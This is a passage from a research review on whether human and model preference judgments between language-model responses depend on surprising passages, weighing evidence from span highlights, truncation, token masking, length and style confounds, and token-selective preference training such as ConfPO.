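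To find out why models prefer their own answers, the researchers sorted pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often the model judge and the human voters picked each one. Four of the six models tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. So did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a follow-up test. For most judges, it made little difference whether they had written one of the answers. The researchers conclude that models prefer their own answers because the text is familiar to them. They couldn't test this on GPT-4, which had the strongest bias towards its own answers, because its probabilities weren't available.

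Comparing judges and people on the same pairs is a good design, because differences in answer quality affect both. But two things could make people look less biased than they are. Human votes are noisy, and noise pulls win rates towards 50%, which flattens the curve for people even if their underlying preference is as strong as the judge's. The perplexity scores also come from each judge's own probabilities, so the test measures how familiar a text is to the judge much better than how familiar it is to people.

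Perplexity doesn't fully explain the judges' choices either. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge model compared answers written in different languages. Its preferences correlated with the difference in log-perplexity at only −0.3 to −0.4, and it favoured English answers even when that difference was the same.

In Tutone and colleagues' study, a model judge also rated the 200 stories. All 11 of its scores fell as perplexity rose, including those for surprise and originality. Who wrote the stories probably explains much of this, because the judge gave every model-written story full marks for creativity and several other qualities. People rated the two groups of stories similarly for creativity, at 3.27 for those by models and 3.16 for those by human writers. At least for fiction, a model judge is a poor substitute for human raters in studies of surprisal and preference.

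Models may acquire this preference from raters, through preference training. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of their training. Preference-trained versions wrote more predictable stories than the base models. Each version also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, and the paper estimated how these choices depended on average surprisal with length held fixed.

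Training hardly changed the judges' preference for predictable or unpredictable stories. For each extra nat of surprisal per token, the OLMo-2 base model was 5.7 percentage points less likely to pick a story, and the fully trained version was 6.9 points less likely. Zephyr leaned slightly towards unpredictable stories before preference training and more so afterwards. The estimates are imprecise because there were only ten story prompts, but the data make it unlikely that training moved any judge towards predictable stories by more than about 7 points per nat. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues' α of 0.57 corresponds to about 14 points per nat when two responses are evenly matched.

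The comparison is rough, because a model with uncertain verdicts will show only a weak preference for anything, and these were small models judging fiction. Their verdicts also depended on how the question was worded. When asked which story was "more creative", one of the Zephyr models chose a scrambled version of a story over the original 87% of the time, so the figures above come from asking which was "better". Still, Zephyr did not favour predictable stories as a judge, even after preference training on UltraFeedback, in which the preferred response was the more probable one in nearly 60% of pairs.

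## Locating the preference inside a response: highlights, truncation and deletion

A single surprising sentence could determine which response people prefer without changing that response's average surprisal much, so researchers have to examine parts of a response to find such sentences. They have asked raters to mark the passages they liked and disliked. They have also cut responses short and deleted the most common tokens. None of these studies measured how surprising the passages were, so they provide only indirect evidence on the question.

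### Passages that raters marked

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators read pairs of responses and highlighted what they liked and disliked in each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written the responses to demanding questions about a document, such as a restaurant review or a research paper. For every highlight, the annotators ticked reasons from a list of about 20. They chose between the two responses only after marking both.

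The 277 responses received 1,303 "dislike" highlights and 145 "like" highlights, with an average of 3.8 reasons each. The highlights contain about 115,000 words, which is roughly 80 words, or several sentences, per highlight and more than 400 words per response. Some words count twice because highlights could overlap, but the annotators probably marked a large part of what they read.

This doesn't look like a handful of decisive words, but the instructions told annotators to pick spans that would let someone else check their judgment quickly. An annotator might have highlighted a whole paragraph because of one false word.

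Nine in ten highlights mark a fault. Annotators could object that a passage repeats itself, is too wordy, feels generic or copies the source without adding insight, all of which describe text that is easy to predict. Other reasons, such as a factual error or an irrelevant remark, are more likely to apply to surprising text. The paper doesn't report how often annotators ticked each reason, so we can't tell which kind was more common.

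All four annotators marked the same 100 items. Their choices agreed moderately (Fleiss' kappa was 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they hardly ever marked exactly the same spans. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that an annotator who left a passage unmarked might still agree with the criticism of it. Exact agreement is also a strict test, since one person may highlight a clause and another the whole sentence. Even so, if most pairs contained one passage that clearly decided the choice, the annotators should have all marked it more often.

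The paper doesn't report how well the marks predict the choice. Anyone with the data could count how often the response with fewer disliked passages won. Even a strong relation would be hard to interpret, because annotators were instructed to think about their annotations when choosing. Marking the passages may have helped form the preference.

### What training on the marks gained

CH-Wang and colleagues collected the marks to make better training data. Llama rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, guided by the annotator's reasons. This turned each response into a chain of versions, each meant to differ from the last by a single edit. The researchers trained Llama on several kinds of pairs from these chains, with the later version as the preferred one. Four people then compared the trained models' responses to 40 new prompts. The table gives Elo ratings based on their 263 verdicts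 and on a larger set of verdicts from GPT-4. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

| Training pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 1383 | 1355 |
| Two ordinary responses, ranked by an annotator | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original response and the version after one edit | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original response and the fully rewritten version | 1612 | 1617 |
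| Each version and the next one in the chain | 1634 | 1629 |

With human judges, training on the chains of edits beat training on ordinary preference pairs by 169 points, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The 95% interval for that lead is 4 to 247 points, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

The gain shows that criticism of specific passages is useful for training, but not that those passages had determined anyone's choice. The rewrites added new content and drew on the annotators' reasons as well as their highlights. The researchers didn't compare them with rewrites of randomly chosen passages, which might also have improved the responses. They didn't ask people whether each edited version was better than the one before, and suspect that some intermediate versions were worse.

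New raters could make those comparisons. The 1,303 existing edits come close to the experiment on dependence proposed at the beginning. One could measure the surprisal of each disliked passage and test whether raters prefer the edited response more often when the rewritten passage was more surprising. This would be weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because annotators chose the passages and the edits differ in size. Span labels from other projects may not help, since some come mostly from a model. For example, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to produce most of the labels in *Text2Grad*.

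### Can raters report what decided their choice?

Raters can only highlight what they noticed and thought worth mentioning. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how well people know their own reasons for preferring a response. Fifty people each compared pairs of responses and explained their choices on a separate page. In four trials per person, that page showed the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice. They failed to notice the swap in 91% of these 200 trials.

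Many then defended the response they hadn't chosen. One participant had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. The answer swapped in for it called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate, citing a detail that appeared only in that answer. Other participants gave reasons that came from the response they had really chosen, or reasons vague enough to suit either. So people don't always invent their reasons, but a confident explanation isn't good evidence of why someone made a choice.

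CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators were in a better position because they marked passages before choosing, with both responses in front of them, so they were not reconstructing a past decision. But they could still have overlooked influences that nobody would think to highlight. Wu recounts an older experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned its position.

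Raters can't highlight an omission or the length of a response. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was the feature most strongly associated with people's ratings, and the study's survey of their priorities hadn't asked about it. If raters didn't highlight the surprising passages, that would be evidence against their consciously relying on them, but those passages could still affect their preferences in ways they can't report.

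### Measuring the surprisal of a marked passage

The nearest precedent comes from machine translation. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether the translation model's own surprisal could locate the errors that people had marked or corrected in translations. They ranked the tokens by surprisal and computed average precision, which is high when the marked tokens are near the top of the ranking. A random ranking would have an average precision equal to the share of tokens that people marked.

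Surprisal scored 0.43 on one dataset, where a random ranking would score 0.34. On the other two, it scored 0.08 where chance was 0.05, and 0.23 where chance was 0.17. The last dataset had six editors for each translation, and one editor's corrections predicted another's with an average score of 0.28, so surprisal beat chance by about half as much as a second editor did. Entropy worked about as well as surprisal, which suggests that errors are common wherever the model spread its probability over many words, whether or not the word it produced was improbable.

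The same calculation would work for the highlights on chat responses, but the result could differ because translation editors correct mistakes, while CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators also marked repetition and padding. If factual errors have above-average surprisal and repetition has below-average surprisal, the two could cancel out when the marks are pooled, so the analysis should separate the highlights by reason. It should also use the items that all four annotators marked, because Sarti and colleagues found that surprisal agreed better with the number of people who marked a token than with any one person's marks.

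The scoring model should again be a base model with the question in its context, and it should come from outside the Llama family because a Llama model wrote the responses. Whether to include the source document as well is harder to decide. A model given the document will predict quotations from it almost perfectly, but the annotators were told only to skim it. The simplest solution is to compute surprisal with and without the document and trust only results that hold both ways.

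Adding up token surprisals also introduces a small error at word boundaries. Models in the GPT family attach a space to the beginning of a word, so the end of a word is marked only when the next one begins. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive a correction and report that many linguistic studies had computed word probabilities incorrectly. Within a passage, the corrections for neighbouring words cancel, leaving only those at its two ends. These could matter for a single highlighted word but would hardly affect the total for an 80-word passage.

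The length of the highlights is a bigger difficulty. If the other words in a highlight have 3 bits of surprisal each, a five-word phrase with 12 bits per word raises the average to 7.5 bits in a ten-word highlight, but only to about 3.6 in an 80-word one. The analysis should therefore use peak as well as average surprisal, as in the reanalysis proposed for GREAT, and look separately at short highlights, where annotators were more precise.

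Each highlight then needs a comparison passage from the same response, with the same length, a similar position and similarly common words. If the highlights are more surprising than their comparison passages, raters notice or remember surprising text more. To show that choices also depend on surprising text, surprising highlights would have to predict the choice better than unsurprising highlights of the same length. If both kinds predict it equally well, raters are responding to faults in general. The dataset has at most a few hundred choices. With 277, this test could reliably detect an effect that made a response win 58% of the time instead of 50%, but not a much smaller one.

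### Keeping only the opening

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, tried to locate the preference within responses without asking anyone to point it out. They took pairs that already had labels, kept only the first part of each response, and trained models on those parts. In one of their examples, the question is whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Each response answers in its first sentence and then explains the answer, so the first sentence is enough to tell which response is right.

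The table shows how well the method worked at each cut. The first four columns give the accuracy of reward models on RewardBench, a standard test that uses complete responses, where guessing would score 50%. People wrote the responses in SHP, while models wrote those in the other datasets. The last column gives the length-adjusted win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO training on Skywork. Its win rate before training was 21.5%.

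| Share of each response kept | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow | SHP | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.9% | 73.9% | 66.0% | 70.1% | 24.9% |
| 50% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 72.2% | 70.6% | 25.2% |
| 40% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 69.9% | 24.9% |
| 33% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 62.4% | 68.8% | 23.5% |
| 25% | 69.9% | 63.6% | 55.6% | 67.1% | 21.1% |

The reward models lost little or no accuracy when the researchers discarded half of every response. With only a quarter left, accuracy fell on all four datasets but stayed above chance, and the benefit of DPO disappeared. The DPO figures are not precise enough to rank the milder cuts, because the benchmark has 805 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.5 points, and DPO on complete responses had gained only 3.5 points.

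Some of the other figures are erratic. On RLHFlow, keeping only the first half of each response raised accuracy on reasoning questions from 60% to 84%. That gain seems too large to come from removing uninformative endings, and is more likely due to something peculiar to the dataset or the training run.

In a further test on UltraFeedback, Qi and colleagues kept shorter openings of the responses and used separate reward models for four criteria, including honesty and helpfulness. Average accuracy was 88% with complete responses and with the first half of each, 80% with the first fifth and 71% with the first tenth. These openings gave higher accuracy than they would if every part of a response contributed an equal amount of independent evidence about which one is better. In that case, accuracy would fall from 88% with complete responses to about 80% with half of each and about 64% with a tenth.

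One explanation, which Qi and colleagues favor, is that the evidence is concentrated at the beginning. But different parts of a response may also repeat the same evidence. A model that makes careless mistakes makes them throughout a response, so any long enough passage will contain some. Similarly, an examiner could probably guess from the first page which of two essays will get the better mark, even if the mark depends mostly on the conclusion. Training on the second halves alone would distinguish these explanations, because they would work just as well if the evidence were spread throughout the response. The paper doesn't include that comparison.

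The cuts also preserved information about length. The researchers kept the same fraction of every response, so the longer response in a pair remained longer. A reward model could therefore learn to favour length from the openings alone. Cutting every response to the same number of tokens would remove most of this information.

More importantly, the labels came from people or models that had the complete responses, and nobody judged the shortened texts. The results therefore show that openings predict the labels, but not that openings determined them. The PreferRead recordings showed that raters skip more words later in a response, so it is plausible that the opening plays a special role. Researchers could test this by showing new raters only the openings, or by joining the opening of one response to the ending of the other where the two fit together.

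Even a clear effect of the opening on preferences would not show whether surprisal was the cause. Opening words tend to be hard to predict, but they also often contain the response's most important decision, such as which answer to give or whether to refuse. This is another reason to compare surprising and predictable passages only in similar positions.

### Deleting the common tokens

*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating surprising words from predictable ones, because it selects tokens by how common they are. It uses Anthropic's pairs of helpful and harmless responses, which are also the source of the PreferRead pairs. In these responses, 69 distinct tokens make up 55.1% of the text. In a similar list for another dataset, the common tokens are mostly words like "the" and "of", punctuation and formatting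 marks.

The researchers made three shortened versions of each response. One kept only the common tokens, another kept everything else, and the third had the same number of tokens removed at random. The reward model PairRM then compared the two responses in each pair. The score gap in the table is how much higher, on average, PairRM scored the response that people had chosen.

| Version of the responses | Agreement with human labels | Score gap |
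|---|---|---|
| Complete | 67.8% | 1.90 |
| Common tokens only | 51.7% | 0.09 |
| Common tokens removed | 61.4% | 0.97 |
| As many random tokens removed | 56.7% | 0.60 |

Without the common tokens, PairRM kept 64% of its advantage over the 50% agreement expected by chance, compared with 37% after random deletion. The less common tokens were therefore much more useful to PairRM than a random selection of similar size.

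The Australian example makes this result less surprising. Without its common tokens, "The capital of Australia is Sydney." becomes "capital Australia Sydney", which still conveys the false claim. With only the common tokens left, the Sydney and Canberra answers both become "The of is .", so PairRM would have no basis for choosing between them. Deleting four of the seven tokens at random would remove "Sydney" 57% of the time. Any judge that relied on content words would produce this ranking, whether or not those words were hard to predict.

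PairRM is also a doubtful stand-in for a rater. According to LLM-Blender's model card, *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)*, it has 0.4 billion parameters and was trained on six preference datasets, including Anthropic's. It reproduces Anthropic's labels more often than new readers, who matched them 59% of the time in PreferRead and 56.1% of the time in Wu's experiment. PairRM has probably learned patterns in the dataset that an individual reader wouldn't follow.

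Its training also included little text that had lost half its tokens. Part of the fall from 67.8% to 61.4% may come from broken grammar rather than missing evidence, and random deletion may damage the grammar in a different way. Saini and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of length and coherence limits what the figures for the shortened versions can show. They rely more on the contrast between common and uncommon tokens, which they use to justify a training method that ignores the common ones.

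The same study also has evidence that doesn't involve broken text. In one set of pairs, some tokens were more frequent in chosen responses and others in rejected ones. These tendencies carried over to new pairs about four to five times as strongly for uncommon tokens as for common ones. A reward model had labelled these pairs, so this is not direct evidence about people either.

Counting tokens also misses words whose effect depends on the sentence. "Not" may make one response right and another dangerously wrong. If both cases are equally common, "not" will appear equally often in chosen and rejected responses, so it will look unimportant.

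### Common words can be surprising

Frequency is how often a word occurs across a whole body of text, while surprisal depends on the words before it. *Word Frequency and Predictability Dissociate in Naturalistic Reading* (Shain, 2024) gives the example of a common word, "beer", and a rare one, "cauldron". "Beer" is easier to predict after "She purchased a", but "cauldron" is easier to predict after "She stirred the boiling".

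A word's surprisal in context can differ greatly from its surprisal based on frequency alone. Suppose "Canberra" makes up one word in four million of ordinary text, which gives it a surprisal of 22 bits without context. At the end of "The capital of Australia is Canberra", where it had a probability of 0.9, its surprisal was only 0.15 bits. Suppose "not" makes up one word in 250, which gives it 8 bits without context. In the advice "If someone is having a heart attack, do not call an ambulance", its probability might be one in a thousand, or 10 bits. A test based on frequency would treat "Canberra" as the unusual word, although "not" should alarm a reader more.

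In the sorting example from Yoon and colleagues, the rejected response's mistake was an improbable "1". That digit is common enough overall to be on Saini and colleagues' list of frequent tokens for the preference dataset UltraFeedback, so deleting the tokens on that list would remove the mistake that made the response worse.

Frequency and surprisal overlap, because words like "of" are usually both common and predictable. The deletion test therefore gives weak support to the idea that predictable tokens matter less. But in more than two million reading times, Shain found that a word's rarity and its surprisal each slowed readers down, even after accounting for the other. The two effects added together, with little sign that one changed the other. *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal* (Goodkind and Bicknell, 2021) found a similar separate effect for how probable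 a word is given only the one or two words before it. A study of preference that doesn't control for frequency could easily credit surprisal with an effect of word rarity.

A better deletion test would hold word frequency fixed. Researchers could group each response's tokens by word frequency, split each group into a more surprising and a less surprising half, and check which half's removal reduces agreement with the human labels more. If removing the surprising half does more damage, unpredictability itself marks the tokens that carry the evidence. If the damage is the same, the advantage in Saini and colleagues' test came from content words in general. Using a reward model would make this test inexpensive, but the deletions would still leave broken texts, so a positive result would mainly be a reason to run the experiment with fluent edits and human raters.

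## Length, style and confidence as rival explanations

A rater may prefer one response to another because it is longer, better laid out or more confident, rather than because of any one passage. Researchers have good evidence that such properties predict people's choices. If these properties fully explain the choices, unpredictable passages have no special role.

### Features learned from preference data

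Most studies of style choose a property in advance, such as length, and test whether raters favour it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, instead identified the properties from the data. They used seven preference datasets and left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems.

The method turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, only about four of which are active for a typical pair. For each feature, a language model reads five pairs in which it is strongly active and describes how the responses differ, for example "uses emojis". Another model checks the description against 300 other pairs.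 A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with the difference in word count held fixed.

The researchers compared the features with two more powerful predictors, the complete embeddings and a reward model trained on the same data. They scored each predictor by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. Averaged over five of the datasets, the features achieved 84% of the embeddings' improvement over guessing and 67% of the reward model's. The share of the reward model's improvement was 93% for votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), but only 30% for HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that supplied the pairs for PreferRead.

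The table shows some of the strongest features in three datasets.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Narrative prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions | +36 |
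| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertain or evasive instead of direct | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity | +14 |

Some Community Alignment raters also wrote down why they chose a response. These explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The higher match rate is encouraging, although Wu's experiment with swapped responses showed how unreliable such explanations can be.

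A feature's effect on preferences can reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes, which are hard to predict, made a response more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. A single rule about surprisal is therefore unlikely to fit the raters in all three datasets.

### Confidence and perceived accuracy

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes raters overlook mistakes. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. In instructions hidden from raters, they told the models to sound cautious in some responses, as if they didn't know the topic, and authoritative in others. Crowdworkers marked whether each response contained a factual error, and the researchers checked 300 of the responses themselves.

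| Instruction to the model | Responses with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 responses of each kind, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be due to chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be.

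Besides changing the tone, the instruction tended to make cautious responses shorter, which left fewer facts to get wrong. Of the cautious responses, 24% were refusals, compared with 3.5% when there was no instruction. The table leaves out refusals. Ratings of overall quality also rose with assertiveness (the correlation was 0.68), but this may be because people find good answers more assertive.

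Later work confirms that people usually favour confident answers. Raters in two of Movva and colleagues' datasets marked down caution or uncertainty, and Reddit users favoured definitive answers by 8 points. The exception is PRISM, a dataset with many questions on contested topics such as abortion, where asserting a definite opinion counted against a response by 8 points. In a 2025 experiment on persuasion, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, human advisers used hedging words about 40% more often than language models did. The researchers suggest that the models' confident style helped them win people's trust. These results show which answers people like or follow, but unlike Hosking and colleagues' work, they don't compare the errors people notice with the errors actually present.

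Model judges can have the opposite preference. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset rated by GPT-4V. In pairs of similar length, the preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. A study of tone and human preference therefore needs human labels.

### The pull of length and formatting

The strongest evidence on length comes from an experiment with practising lawyers in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality. In 300 comparisons, the lawyers chose the better document 70.3% of the time, but it was almost always the longer one too. The researchers then had the model rewrite the weaker document to be longer than the better one by about as many words as it had been shorter. The same lawyers then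 chose the better document only 43.7% of the time.

Suppose quality adds Q points to the better document's win rate and length adds L points when that document is longer but subtracts L when it is shorter:

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Then L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0, so length accounts for about two thirds of the original advantage. The estimate is rough, because only 12 lawyers took part and the 95% interval for L runs from 5.7 to 20.5. Yang and colleagues point out that a longer document may contain more useful analysis, and that rewriting may have changed its quality in other ways. The lawyers could also have changed their minds because of one new argument in the added text.

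Length and formatting influence the general public less. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Its Bradley-Terry model also accounts for each answer's length, formatting and language. A difference of one standard deviation in the use of bold text went with 11.0% higher odds of winning, or a 52.6% win rate between two evenly matched models. The increase in odds was 8.3% for length and 16.8% for variety of vocabulary.

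These figures depend on which other measures the model includes, because long answers also tend to have more bold text and lists. Without the other formatting and language measures, the figure for bold text was 27.0%. Length mattered far more among short answers (44.6%) than among long ones (6.3%).

The vocabulary result bears on surprisal because a repeated word is usually easier to predict than a new one. Voters may have liked less predictable text, contrary to typicality bias, or just disliked repetition. In an earlier version of the data, a rough measure of each answer's overall unpredictability did not improve the model once it included length and readability. That measure averaged over the whole answer, so it could easily have missed the effect of a single span.

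Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) warn in *compar:IA* that some of the site's users may vote without reading both answers carefully. These voters can still see which answer is longer and which has more bold text, but an unexpected phrase can't influence them if they haven't read it.

### When one passage sets the style

A property of a whole response can come from one passage. In one of Hosking and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to make sloe gin, and the cautious answer begins, "I don't know much about making sloe gin", then explains how to make ordinary gin. Few readers would have predicted that opening sentence, and it sets the tone of the whole answer.

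A preference could rest on just a few words, even if they aren't surprising. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) compares confident and hedged answers to job-interview questions, such as "My greatest strength is problem-solving" and "I think one of my strengths is problem-solving". Language models scored the hedged answers lower, in some cases by more than a point, though people might react differently. "I think" is unsurprising here because it is a very common way to begin an answer about oneself.

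The sustainability feature in Community Alignment may reflect raters' reactions to unexpected remarks. One user asked for ideas for a stylish formal outfit, and the rejected response began by saying that sustainability should be at the forefront of fashion choices. Movva and colleagues doubt that hostility to environmentalism explains the result, because three quarters of the dataset's raters describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. They think sustainability was irrelevant to what users had asked. An irrelevant remark is usually hard to predict from the prompt, so raters may have been reacting to an unexpected opening. The method can't show this, because each embedding summarises a whole response and the features are derived from responses without their prompts.

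Refusals are the clearest example of a short passage deciding a comparison. In another of Hosking and colleagues' experiments, refusing a reasonable request lowered a response's overall score more than any other fault, including factual errors. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Pasch in which refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of Chatbot Arena comparisons, compared with 36% for other responses. Kireyev's own study compared near-identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In seven of 13 combinations of model and dataset, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message.

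But a refusal may have low average surprisal, because many refusals are stock phrases. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 23% of refusals gave no reason. Suppose a refusal has ten tokens. The first has a probability of 0.01, because the scoring model gave most of the probability to ways of starting an answer, and each of the others has a probability of 0.9. The first token has 6.6 bits of surprisal, but the average is only 0.8 bits per token. If this refusal lost to an ordinary answer, an analysis of average surprisal would count the result as a preference for unpredictable text. Raters also mark a refusal down for leaving out the answer, and surprisal can't measure that omission because it is computed only from the text that is present.

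### Patterns in the data and reasons for a choice

A feature can predict choices across a dataset without having caused them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked at 2,500 pairs of responses that developers had used to train reward models. A response won 65.5% of the time when it was the only one in its pair to contain a list, and 54.4% of the time when it was the only one to contain jargon.

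The researchers then had a language model rewrite responses to add one feature at a time while changing as little else as possible, and asked people to choose between the versions. They tested five features, with 100 pairs for each. On average, the features had a slightly negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12).

Lists seem to be an exception. The reward models nearly always scored the version with a list higher, and their rankings differed from people's on only about 15% of these pairs, so people must usually have preferred the list too. For jargon, the rankings differed on more than half the pairs. Responses with jargon may have won in the original data because they were better in other ways.

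A dataset could show strong effects of style even if a surprising phrase had decided every choice. Suppose the phrase was different each time, perhaps a false date, a good joke or an insult. No phrase would recur often enough to become one of Movva and colleagues' 32 features. If good phrases outnumbered bad ones, longer responses would contain more good phrases and win more often, so a regression would show an effect of length.

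### What span surprisal adds

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure how much span surprisal improves predictions of raters' choices once length, formatting and tone are already in the model. Zilinskas and colleagues' model needs only a few more terms:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of model A − strength of model B) + Σ γ × (difference in each style feature) + δ₁ × (difference in average surprisal) + δ₂ × (difference in peak surprisal)

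The style features should include hedging and refusal as well as formatting and length. Length alone may explain GREAT's result for total surprisal. Peak surprisal is again the highest five-word average. The researchers would fit the model with and without the δ₂ term on some of the votes, then compare how well the two versions predict the rest.

The French data should be large enough. If the estimate of δ₂ were as precise as the one for vocabulary, the test could reliably detect an effect that raised the odds of winning by about 2.5% per standard deviation. Between evenly matched models, a difference of one standard deviation would then raise the win rate from 50% to 50.6%.

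A δ₂ near zero would still be ambiguous, because raters may reward some surprising passages and penalise others. The analysis should therefore also use the content of the passages. The model could be fitted twice, once with an embedding of each response's most surprising span and once with an embedding of an equally long, predictable span from a similar position. If the surprising spans improved predictions no more than the predictable ones, that would be good evidence against a special role for surprisal.

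Controlling for tone can also remove part of the effect being tested. If one unexpected sentence makes a whole answer sound unsure, a regression that already includes tone will attribute that sentence's effect to tone instead of surprisal. Researchers should therefore also report how much the style features add to a model that already includes surprisal. Where surprisal and style could each explain the same votes, regression can't separate their effects. Separating them would require rewriting the surprising passage while keeping the response's length, layout and tone the same.

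## Training on the least probable tokens only

Some researchers train on ordinary preference pairs but let only the improbable tokens affect the loss. Yoon and colleagues did this with ConfPO, citing surprisal theory as their reason for trying it. Their experiments suggest that developers can ignore more than half the tokens without harming the trained model, and they conclude, roughly, that the improbable tokens contained the preference. But the experiments are weak evidence about raters, because improbable tokens have the largest effect on training whatever the reason for a label.

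### How ConfPO selects tokens

ConfPO is a modification of SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability under the policy:

r(response) = β × (1 / number of tokens) × Σ log p(token)

Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − γ), where γ is a margin by which the chosen response should lead. ConfPO has the same loss but computes each score from only some of the tokens:

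r(response) = β × (1 / number of kept tokens) × Σ log p(kept token)

ConfPO trains only on tokens whose probability is no higher than the average for their response. In the false answer about Australia's capital, six tokens have a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" has 0.01. The average is 0.77, so ConfPO would train only on "Sydney". The other tokens still serve as context for the ones that follow. The policy has to compute all these probabilities anyway, so the selection adds almost no computation.

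The rule is much less selective in real responses. ConfPO kept about 40% of tokens at the start of training and 45% to 49% by the end. If the average token probability in a response is 0.75, a token with a probability of 0.7 is kept, even though its surprisal is only about half a bit. ConfPO therefore removes the most predictable part of a text but does not isolate its most unpredictable passages.

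Yoon and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold, the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is never higher than the ordinary average. It did slightly worse on both models they tested. The differences are within the margin of error, but there is no sign that concentrating further on improbable tokens helps. The tokens ConfPO kept were spread about evenly through the responses, so it wasn't simply selecting openings.

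### What the benchmarks measured

Before building ConfPO, Yoon and colleagues used SimPO to train three versions of a model: one on all tokens, one on only those with above-average probability, and one on only those with below-average probability. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's. Training on only the less probable tokens worked better than training on all tokens, while training on only the more probable ones brought no improvement or made the model worse.

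They then compared the finished method with ordinary SimPO on four models. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled figures correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Starting model | SimPO, length-controlled | ConfPO, length-controlled | SimPO, raw | ConfPO, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base (7B) | 27.1% | 28.9% | 23.4% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3-Base (8B) | 27.0% | 28.3% | 25.7% | 32.7% |
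| Mistral-Instruct (7B) | 37.0% | 39.1% | 37.3% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3-Instruct (8B) | 48.8% | 49.1% | 44.4% | 45.0% |

ConfPO did better in every row, and it also gained 0.2 to 3.1 points on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder prompts. But the length-controlled gains are only 0.3 to 2.1 points, and the raw win rates have a standard error of about 1.6. The largest raw gain, 7 points for Llama-3-Base, came with answers 52% longer. The same selection rule seemed to help DPO more, raising length-controlled win rates from 18.1% to 23.3% and from 25.4% to 29.4%, though some of that gain may reflect different tuning, because the plain DPO models came from another research group.

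Training on the same share of tokens chosen at random did worse than training on all of them (23.3% for Mistral-Base and 24.0% for Llama-3-Base). This shows that the choice of tokens matters, but not that predictable tokens are harmful, because random selection also discards more than half of the improbable ones. With a single pass through the data, the model never trains on those discarded tokens.

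Training on the predictable tokens may have failed for a reason unrelated to preference. The log-probability of a token with a probability of 0.98 can rise by at most about 0.02 nats. Training on such tokens therefore widens the gap between two responses mainly by making ordinary words in the rejected one less probable, which could easily damage the model's writing. The predictable tokens did contain some information about the labels, since all three versions learned to score the chosen response higher in most training pairs.

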